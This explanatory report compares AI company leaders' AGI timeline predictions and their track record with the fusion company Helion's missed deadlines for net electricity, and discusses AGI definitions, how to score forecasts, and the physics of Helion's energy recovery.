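# Could AGI arrive by around 2030? How timeline claims from AI and fusion leaders have held up

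## What counts as AGI, and what counts as fusion power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Fusion power is electricity made from the energy that light atoms release when they join, the process that heats the sun. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI by around 2030. The fusion company Helion Energy plans to start a commercial plant in 2028, and its rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to deliver power in the early 2030s.

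Some of the same people are backing both AGI and fusion. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, invested $9.5 million in the fusion company Helion in 2015 and another $375 million in 2021 (Booth, 2025, *Why the AI Industry Is Betting on a Fusion Energy Breakthrough*). He left Helion's board in March 2026, when OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together, but kept a financial interest (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). The talks reportedly concerned the equivalent of 5 gigawatts of fusion electricity for OpenAI by 2030, a hundred times the 50 megawatts that Helion has agreed to sell to Microsoft. Helion said only that it had announced no new customers. SoftBank, which funds OpenAI, has also backed Helion, and Nvidia and Google have invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

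Predictions of fusion power are older than predictions of AGI, and enough of their dates have passed to check them. But comparing the two requires knowing what would have counted as success, and both fields are vague about this. A company could truthfully announce "AGI" or "electricity from fusion" years before it had built what most people understand by those words.

### Three definitions of AGI

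The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the most detailed definition. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs.

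The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, instead uses AGI to mean an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An AI can meet this definition at any price, even if only the company that built it has access to it.

OpenAI's definition is looser. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, and "most" could mean little more than half. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, connected the remark to the Charter.

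Three imaginary systems show how far apart these definitions lie. Assume that each works without supervision.

| Imaginary system | OpenAI's Charter | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats ordinary workers on 60% of all paid work, but loses to good professionals | Met | Not met | Not met |
| On sale at twice the human cost; beats 90th-percentile professionals on 95% of tasks in every desk job, but loses to the top experts | Met, if desk work makes up most of the value | Met | Not met |
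| Matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but costs 20 times as much as people and stays inside the company | Met, on the same condition | Not met | Met |

The system in the top row could plausibly arrive years before the others. The lower two rows show that a system could meet either strict definition without meeting the other. If a company built the expensive in-house system, it would have AGI by the AI Futures Project's definition, but the Institute's definition would not be met until the price fell and the product went on sale. If the cost halved each year, it would take two years to fall from 20 times the human cost to 5 times. The word "every" could add to the delay, because a single occupation where AI lagged, such as court interpreting, would be enough to hold up the milestone.

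The Institute also varies its wording. A footnote in its report describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition sets a higher standard of quality and no cap on cost, and a respondent who had it in mind might well give a later date.

The 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* sets a lower bar, requiring only the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University went further in 2023, arguing that the language models of the time already qualified because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Part of the difficulty, Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, is that a system's level of intelligence and its generality are separate matters. A pocket calculator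 is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who speak of AGI often treat the two qualities as one.

People who use the same definition can still disagree about whether a model meets it. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considered the same definition and disagreed. Brockman's statement about Astra is even harder to assess. He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he specified no definition, test or threshold. The review also finds that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

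OpenAI's GDPval, a test made up of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to the Charter's wording. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra at the launch. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a piece in a newsletter critical of the company, treats that omission as significant. A high score would not have proved the claim, since GDPval covers one-off tasks and not whole jobs held over months, but it would have been more relevant than the mathematics and hacking scores that OpenAI did publish. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

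### From a fusion reaction to a power station

Fusion joins light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, whereas today's nuclear power stations split heavy ones. The nuclei of light atoms repel each other, so they fuse only in a plasma (an extremely hot, electrically charged gas) that is held or squeezed for long enough. Designs differ mainly in how they do this. Commonwealth Fusion Systems confines the plasma with powerful magnets. The National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory, compresses a tiny fuel pellet with lasers, and Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other at about a million miles an hour. Fusion is appealing because it would generate electricity without carbon emissions, the long-lived radioactive waste of ordinary nuclear power, or the weather dependence of solar and wind.

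A fusion reaction in a laboratory is a long way from a useful power station. The milestones in between are as follows:

1. A machine produces fusion reactions. Scientists have been doing this for decades.
2. The reactions release more energy than the heating put into the fuel. The ratio of these two amounts is the scientific gain, or Q, so the milestone is Q above 1. The National Ignition Facility announced that it had reached it in December 2022.
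3. The whole machine makes more electricity than it consumes. This is net electricity, which engineers also call engineering break-even.
4. A plant delivers power to the grid.
5. A plant delivers power reliably and at a price that can compete with other sources.

According to Booth, no private company had reached a scientific gain above 1 by October 2025. Tammy Ma works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the National Ignition Facility. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (May 2026), she said that no other facility or approach had come close to the National Ignition Facility's energy gain. Ma is speaking of her own laboratory, but it has now repeated the result several times.

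The step from Q above 1 to net electricity is larger than it sounds, because Q leaves out most of the power station. In an invented example, heaters deliver 50 units of energy to the fuel and fusion releases 100, so Q is 2. But the heaters are only 50% efficient, so they draw 100 units of electricity, and the magnets, pumps and cooling draw another 20. The heat available is 150 units, the 100 from fusion plus the 50 that went in, and a steam turbine that turns 40% of this into electricity yields 60 units. The plant therefore uses 120 units of electricity to make 60, despite a Q of 2.

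To find the gain that such a machine would need, let *h* be the share of the heaters' electricity that reaches the fuel and *e* the share of the heat that the turbine converts. Let *a* be the electricity that the rest of the plant uses for each unit of heating delivered. The machine produces net electricity when

*e* × (Q + 1) > 1/*h* + *a*

With the numbers above (*e* = 0.4, *h* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4), Q has to exceed 5. If the heaters were lasers that were 10% efficient, Q would have to exceed 25.

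The formula assumes a steam turbine, which Helion does not plan to use. Its machine is meant to recover electricity directly from the changing magnetic field around the plasma, and its chief executive, David Kirtley, told Booth that the setup already recaptures about 96% of the energy put in. If that holds for the whole machine, fusion has to supply only the missing 4% plus whatever the rest of the plant uses, so net electricity is possible in principle with Q well below 1. Q is therefore a poor yardstick for Helion in particular. However, a high recovery rate shows only that the machine loses little of the energy it started with. It doesn't show how much fusion takes place, and Kirtley declined to share results from Polaris, the company's latest prototype.

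Net electricity is the clearer test because it applies to every design. It is also stricter than "electricity from fusion", which a machine achieves by converting any amount of fusion energy into electricity. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion has since replaced net electricity with this looser phrase in its stated goal for Polaris.

Even a machine that produces an energy surplus may be far from a working plant. The National Ignition Facility's lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power station of that type would need about ten shots a second, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told Gizmodo. Ten shots a second is 864,000 a day. The plant would also need materials that survive years of radiation and heat. Most designs also need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that the plant would have to make for itself.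 Shutaro Takeda, who co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, argues that combining all of this in one system is now a bigger obstacle than the plasma physics. His company sells fusion engineering, which may influence his view, but Gleason also puts materials first.

### What a usable forecast contains

Nobody can score a prediction about either technology unless it includes an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion (a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the event happened). Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs the fusion startup Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that engineering break-even is "likely to occur within the next 10 years". That gives an event and a date, but "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and it is unclear who would measure the machine's consumption or how long the surplus would have to last.

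The Forecasting Research Institute's survey question has all the parts of a forecast: an event (AGI as the Institute defines it), a deadline (2100), a probability from each respondent, and a resolution criterion (more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists). A vote is sensible when no accepted test is available, but it changes the question slightly, because respondents are predicting what their fellow panelists will believe. An AGI system could be on sale for some time before most of them were convinced.

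Forecasters often summarise their view with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle member's answer. Two forecasters can have similar medians and still disagree widely about how late the event might come. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median is November 2027 and Lifland's is January 2030, about two years apart. But Kokotajlo is 90% confident that the milestone will come by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same confidence is October 2070, more than 40 years later.

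A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. In the Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 on the assumption that it does. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%, which is reached only some years later. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowing it down. An estimate of when the milestone will actually arrive has to allow for such delays.

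Company leaders rarely give probabilities, but a contract can roughly define what would count as meeting a forecast. Helion's agreement with Microsoft requires its first plant to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028", according to a company director quoted by Neuhauser. Helion faces financial penalties if it is late, but it is unclear whether the plant must also supply electricity by then. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, certain payments were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, which the contract reportedly tied to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies removed that condition in April 2026, Tech Trenches notes, about four months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

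## What have AI company leaders predicted, and which predictions have come true?

Most heads of AI companies who have given a date for AGI, or something close to it, have picked one between the end of 2026 and 2030. Few of those deadlines have passed, but enough of these leaders' shorter-term predictions can now be checked to give some idea of how far to trust the longer-term ones.

### Predictions that are still open

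Headlines often make these forecasts sound bolder than they were. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no date for building it. He then suggested that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might start working in companies in 2025. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two into a forecast of AGI in 2025. That same month, TIME reported, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029.

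Altman's best-known statement about 2030 is also much weaker than its headline suggests. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Altman telling the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extremely capable models doing things that people can't do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, arguably met that standard in 2020. Fortune ran the article again in June 2026, so readers could easily mistake it for a new forecast.

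Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also hedges more than the coverage of him suggests. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he predicted that AI would be better than humans at almost everything in two to three years. But Windows Central also quotes him saying that he didn't know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer. Two months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four" years. He was 70 or 80% confident, and this is one of the few leaders' forecasts that includes a probability.

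Amodei's dates have barely moved since. In a January 2026 essay he still expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives his timescale as a year or two. That points to 2027 or early 2028, the same as his forecast at Davos a year earlier. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there", a margin as long as the wait he was forecasting.

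Anthropic has been more specific than its chief executive. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades forecasts, includes the company's 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic said such a system would be able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. This deadline is only months away, and the description is detailed enough for outsiders to argue about specific items.

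Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has moved his AGI prediction earlier. According to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. NDTV reports that in May 2026 he told a reporter it would come in 2029 or 2030. By October he was saying two to three years. In ten months, the early end of his range moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and the late end from 2035 to 2029.

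It is less clear how much he has changed his mind. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets report different earlier figures. Taylor also quotes him saying in 2025 that AI able to invent a theory like relativity, his benchmark for AGI, was probably three to five years away. That would put it between 2028 and 2030, close to his current prediction.

Hassabis at least proposes a test, which is to train an AI only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery itself. News reports describe two versions, and an AI could pass one and fail the other. The Free Press Journal gives a cutoff of 1911 and says the AI has to derive general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives a cutoff of 1901 and says the AI has to reach Einstein's results of 1905.

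Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has barely changed his forecast. In 2011 he centred it on 2028, and in 2025 he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. He deserves credit for consistency, but because he gives only even odds, whether AGI arrives by 2028 would tell us little about his judgement.

Between July and September 2026, Elon Musk of xAI gave three different deadlines for AI to surpass humans. In July he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five years, according to *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026). In a post of 31 August, quoted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), he expected AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass people in all fields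 by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. The September prediction apparently includes physical work, which the August one did not.

In October 2025 Altman also announced a narrower goal, an internal OpenAI target of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reports an unnamed OpenAI executive's view that the company was 80% of the way to AGI and would have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what the company has running internally.

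| Who and when | Prediction | Latest date | What would count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executive, September 2026 | An AGI system inside the company | End of 2026 | No test given | 钛媒体 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems" | Early 2027 | Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, plus the other listed abilities | Taylor |
| Musk, August 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | No test given | Marcus |
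| Amodei, January 2025 | "Better than almost all humans at almost everything" | Early 2028, possibly later | No test given | Windows Central |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No test given | Altman's announcement |
| Legg, 2025 | "50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Taylor |
| Altman, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during [Trump's] term" | January 2029 | No test given; he called AGI "a very sloppy term" | TIME |
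| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years: "It's soon" | October 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | The Free Press Journal |
| Altman, September 2025 | "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | 2030 | No test given | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

### Predictions that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks eleven prominent predictions about AI and uses AI models to check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five of the predictions, four as misses and one as a hit. Of the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton's and Musk's predictions were wrong, Amodei's came true late, and Altman's was worded too loosely to judge.

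Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, was working part-time for Google in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The number of radiologists in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the profession still had a shortage in 2025. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about his forecast, which was about how well software would perform, not how many radiologists hospitals would employ. Even so, no software could do a radiologist's whole job by 2021, although some matched radiologists on narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality.

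Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. The Ledger and Marcus, a longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, both judge that he was wrong. Taylor rates the prediction "mostly false", but cautions that AI's abilities are too uneven for an easy comparison. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten challenges for AI, some of them within reach of ordinary people. Taylor found that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps manage one, a test of reading comprehension, but not four others. The top score at that point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was about 37%. Models have improved a great deal since Musk's deadline.

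Musk has since moved the date back by two years. In April 2024 his milestone was about 20 months away, and in August 2026 it was still 16 months away. Marcus complains that Musk pushed the deadline back without saying so. That is mostly fair, although the new claim leaves out physical work and requires AI to be superhuman at everything else. Taylor also quotes Musk as saying in 2025 that he expected "digital superintelligence", which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, either that year or "next year for sure". That prediction has until the end of December 2026 to come true, but Musk's August post suggests that he no longer expects it to.

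At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first prediction is hard to check because he didn't say whose code he meant, and the second can't be false because he said only that it "may" happen.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction in the way most favourable to him, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, looked mainly at merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase. Just over seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of this code across Anthropic, and around 90% in a minority of teams. The share would have been closer to 90% if it had included all useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once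 and discards. The estimates rely partly on private conversations with staff, because Anthropic had published no precise figure.

By then Amodei was calling the prediction a success. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood is more troubled by the reluctance to admit that the prediction missed than by the miss.

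The prediction was late, though, rather than simply wrong. AI was writing roughly half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Redwood expected the 90% mark to be reached 9 to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. That would be 2 to 3.3 times as long as the midpoint of Amodei's range, 4.5 months. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded in March 2026 that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. This is an impression, not a measurement, but the blogger began as a sceptic who had noted the prediction a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it.

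Taylor still grades the prediction as false, arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. This is a reasonable complaint. If AI writes 90% of the lines and people write as many as before, the total is ten times larger. But Redwood guessed that programmers at that point would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Amodei partly anticipated this when he told the same audience that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. So he could be nearly right about the number even though many listeners misunderstood what it meant.

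One late prediction is only weak evidence that Amodei is overconfident. Redwood suggests reading "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, and a well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% will still be wrong about a third of the time. Someone who had put the chance of failure at 70%, rather than the 35% this reading implies, would have outscored Amodei by one bit, a standard unit for comparing forecasters, because log₂(0.70/0.35) = 1. Redwood's author, who expected the miss, claims slightly more than one bit, which is a small margin.

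Altman's prediction about agents isn't really testable. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger lists this as a miss, but "may" allows for either outcome, and Altman gave no threshold for a material change. The Anthropic figures show why a threshold matters. A company where AI writes half the code has changed how it works, but its output could have doubled or barely grown.

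Statements that AGI has already arrived have the same problem. Brockman is now vague about when it happened. After the launch of Astra, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He was sharing a similar declaration by Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on. Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Astra met only one or two of the requirements in Marcus's own ten-point definition. Brockman did concede one mistake, telling Fortune (2026) that he had expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had arrived in bits and pieces.

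The Ledger's only hit is the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The prediction came from a public 2021 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, rather than from a company leader. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one because he gave the higher probability, but calling it a "hit" is misleading because both men thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely.

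Some leaders' predictions that the Ledger doesn't track have come true. Taylor's collection includes OpenAI's 2025 prediction that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By September 2026, Brockman was telling reporters that OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for 100 years, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. The first half of the forecast has therefore come true, and the second half looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. "World-class" is vague, but solving century-old problems is a reasonable interpretation of it, and his timing was close.

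### The older record

AI researchers have confidently predicted human-level AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could not. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, although Minsky later disputed the quotation. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

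In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at such predictions more systematically. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI among 257 statements about the future of AI that a research institute had collected. They reduced each to a single year, then compared experts' predictions with those of non-experts, and recent predictions with old ones that had already failed.

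The experts disagreed with one another by many decades, so most of them had to be wrong. Their predictions also looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, which is soon enough to interest people but too far off to be checked soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people tend to predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

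The study's collection of predictions was not a random sample, and turning a loose remark into a single year takes some guesswork. Most of the predicted dates were also still in the future in 2012, so the study is better evidence that forecasters disagreed than that they were too optimistic. Today's company leaders depart from the pattern of 15 to 25 years by predicting AGI in one to five years, which makes their predictions bolder but also much easier to check.

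### How much a short list can show

The Ledger's five settled predictions are too few to judge how reliable these leaders are in general. If the five were a random sample of everything prominent people have predicted about AI, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% (the 95% confidence interval). Adding just the OpenAI and Schmidt predictions would raise the score from one in five (20%) to three in seven (43%).

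The Ledger's stated aim is to log the loudest public predictions, so its list isn't a random sample, and bold predictions fail more often than dull ones. Taylor, whose larger collection also shows mostly overestimates for 2025, notes that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Only the predictions with short deadlines have come due, so nobody can yet say whether Hassabis's prediction for 2029 is any better than Musk's for 2025.

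The record supports a narrower criticism. When leaders have named a specific ability and a date within a year or two, the ability has sometimes arrived late, as with Amodei's 90%, and sometimes on time. Musk's much broader claim, that AI would surpass people in general, failed, and he repeated it with a new date. Progress in 2025 was also slower than the AI Futures Project predicted in its scenario *AI 2027*, at about 65% of the predicted pace according to the group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). These delays are a reason to add time to a forecast of AGI, but a much weaker reason to dismiss it. Amodei's coding prediction took 2 to 3.3 times as long as he said it would. If his January 2025 estimate of two to three years for AGI were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive between early 2029 and late 2034. However, one example is a poor basis for a correction, and AGI is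 far harder to achieve than writing code.

Some achievements have come sooner than most people expected. DeepMind started work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2016. Hassabis recalls in McDowell (2026) that most people then thought the problem was at least 10 or 20 years from a solution. The version that largely solved it appeared in 2020. Hassabis is describing his own success, so he may be overstating how distant a solution seemed. Two other examples are better documented because the forecasts were published beforehand. Christiano had published his 8% estimate before the Olympiad gold medal, and the mathematical research of 2026 went well beyond the "very small discoveries" that OpenAI had forecast a year earlier.

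In 2023 Taylor asked language models to write a sequence of exactly 20 words in which certain words repeat twice or three times in a row. Taylor predicted that by 2025 models might learn to solve that exact puzzle but would still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. Taylor now marks this prediction as false, having underestimated how much models would gain from being trained to reason step by step.

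## Has Helion kept to its dates for fusion electricity?

Helion has missed several deadlines, including two for net electricity. In 2021 it planned to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, and it later aimed for the end of 2025, but by early December 2026 it had announced no such result. Its next deadline is to start a power plant for Microsoft in 2028, but the company has become vaguer about what will happen that year. Almost every other fusion company is aiming for the 2030s at the earliest.

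### How the machine works

John Slough, a physicist then at the University of Washington, spent decades studying the kind of plasma that Helion uses, often on small government contracts. Around 2008 he hired David Kirtley, a young aerospace engineer who saw a possible business in the research, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. Kirtley and a technician, Chris Pihl, took the idea to the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. Slough, who also co-founded Helion, is now its sharpest critic.

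The machine is a long tube that works in pulses, each lasting less than a millisecond. Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* describes a pulse in five steps:

1. **Formation.** At each end of the tube, the machine heats fuel into a plasma, which magnets shape into a ring rather like a smoke ring. Physicists call this shape a field-reversed configuration.
2. **Acceleration.** Magnets fire the two rings towards each other.
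3. **Compression.** The rings collide and merge in the middle, which heats them, and a powerful magnetic field squeezes them to more than 100 million degrees Celsius.
4. **Fusion.** Nuclei in the plasma fuse and release energy, and the plasma expands.
5. **Recovery.** The expanding plasma pushes back on the magnetic field. The changing field drives a current in the coils around the tube, and this current recharges the capacitors (devices that store electricity and release it very quickly) that powered the pulse.

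The rings largely hold themselves in place, so the machine needs fewer and weaker magnets than most rival designs. But the rings are hard to keep stable. Slough compares them to a spinning top, which works well until someone interferes with it.

### Why recovering the energy matters

The capacitors of Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, store about 50 megajoules (MJ), or 14 kilowatt-hours, about half a day's electricity for an American home. If the machine recovers 95% of this energy after each pulse, the figure used in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* (Kirtley, 2025), it loses 2.5 MJ, which fusion has to replace. Helion's models suggest that the machine can turn more than 85% of the plasma's energy into electricity. If it captures 85% of the energy from fusion, it breaks even when fusion releases 2.5/0.85, or about 2.9 MJ, per pulse.

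More generally, let *E* be the energy put in, *r* the share of it that the machine recovers, and *f* the share of the fusion energy that it captures. The fusion energy needed to break even is

(1 − *r*) × *E* / *f*

| Machine, with 50 MJ put in per pulse | Fusion energy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Recovers 95% of the input | 2.9 MJ |
| Recovers 90% of the input | 5.9 MJ |
| Recovers 80% of the input | 11.8 MJ |
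| Recovers 95%, but runs on deuterium and tritium | 14.7 MJ |
| Turns 40% of all the heat into electricity with a steam turbine | 75 MJ |

These figures leave out cooling, controls and everything else a real plant has to power, but they show why recovery matters so much to Helion. At 95% recovery, its machine needs about a twenty-fifth of the fusion energy that the steam-driven machine needs. If recovery falls to 90%, that requirement doubles.

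When deuterium and tritium (two forms of hydrogen) fuse, about 80% of the energy goes into neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they don't push on the magnetic field, and the coils can capture only the remaining fifth. Helion therefore wants to run its commercial plants on deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium. That reaction puts most of its energy into charged particles but needs a much hotter plasma.

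A remark by Kirtley suggests that Helion's margin for producing net electricity is thin even if everything works. He said that existing power electronics lose 5 to 10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving these losses could double a fusion system's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*. If the electronics account for all the losses, halving them doubles the output only when the captured fusion energy is 1.5 times the losses. With losses of 2.5 MJ, the machine would capture 3.75 MJ and have 1.25 MJ to sell, and halving the losses would double that to 2.5 MJ. Losses 50% higher than planned would leave nothing to sell.

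*Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026) reported in October that the US government may help pay for chips that handle Helion's large electrical pulses more efficiently. Kirtley doesn't expect the chips to be ready before the company's first power plant starts.

### Polaris and the 2024 deadline

Helion (2021) announced in November that it had raised $500 million to finish building Polaris, and that investors would provide another $1.7 billion if it reached certain milestones. It expected the prototype to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Kirtley said that the sixth prototype, Trenta, had already "demonstrated that we can reach this pivotal milestone". In 2023 he still expected Polaris to start up and generate electricity in 2024, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*.

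Polaris only began operating at the end of 2024. Wikipedia's article *Helion Energy* gives the end of 2025 as a revised target for net electricity, and Helion missed that too. Scientific American noted in mid-2026 that no published results had confirmed a net gain.

Polaris has made progress in other ways. In January 2026 it ran on deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees, up from Trenta's 100 million. Helion (2026) described both as firsts for a private fusion company. Ryan McBride, a fusion researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed some of the data and said he saw evidence of the fusion reactions and the temperature. A senior fusion official at the US Department of Energy also saw data and praised the progress. Their comments appeared in Helion's own press release, but there is little reason to doubt the two results.

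However, neither result shows how close Polaris is to making a surplus. The amount of fusion depends on the plasma's density, its temperature and how long it lasts, as Kirtley explains in his article, but Helion announced only the temperature. That temperature is also below the 250 to 300 million degrees the company says it needs for commercial operation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*.

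Helion has meanwhile replaced its goal of net electricity with the looser one of "electricity from fusion". In *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, Helion explains that "net" didn't fit the prototype's commercial aims and was less clear than the company had intended. Neuhauser reports that Helion also said the fusion industry had not defined "net electricity" well.

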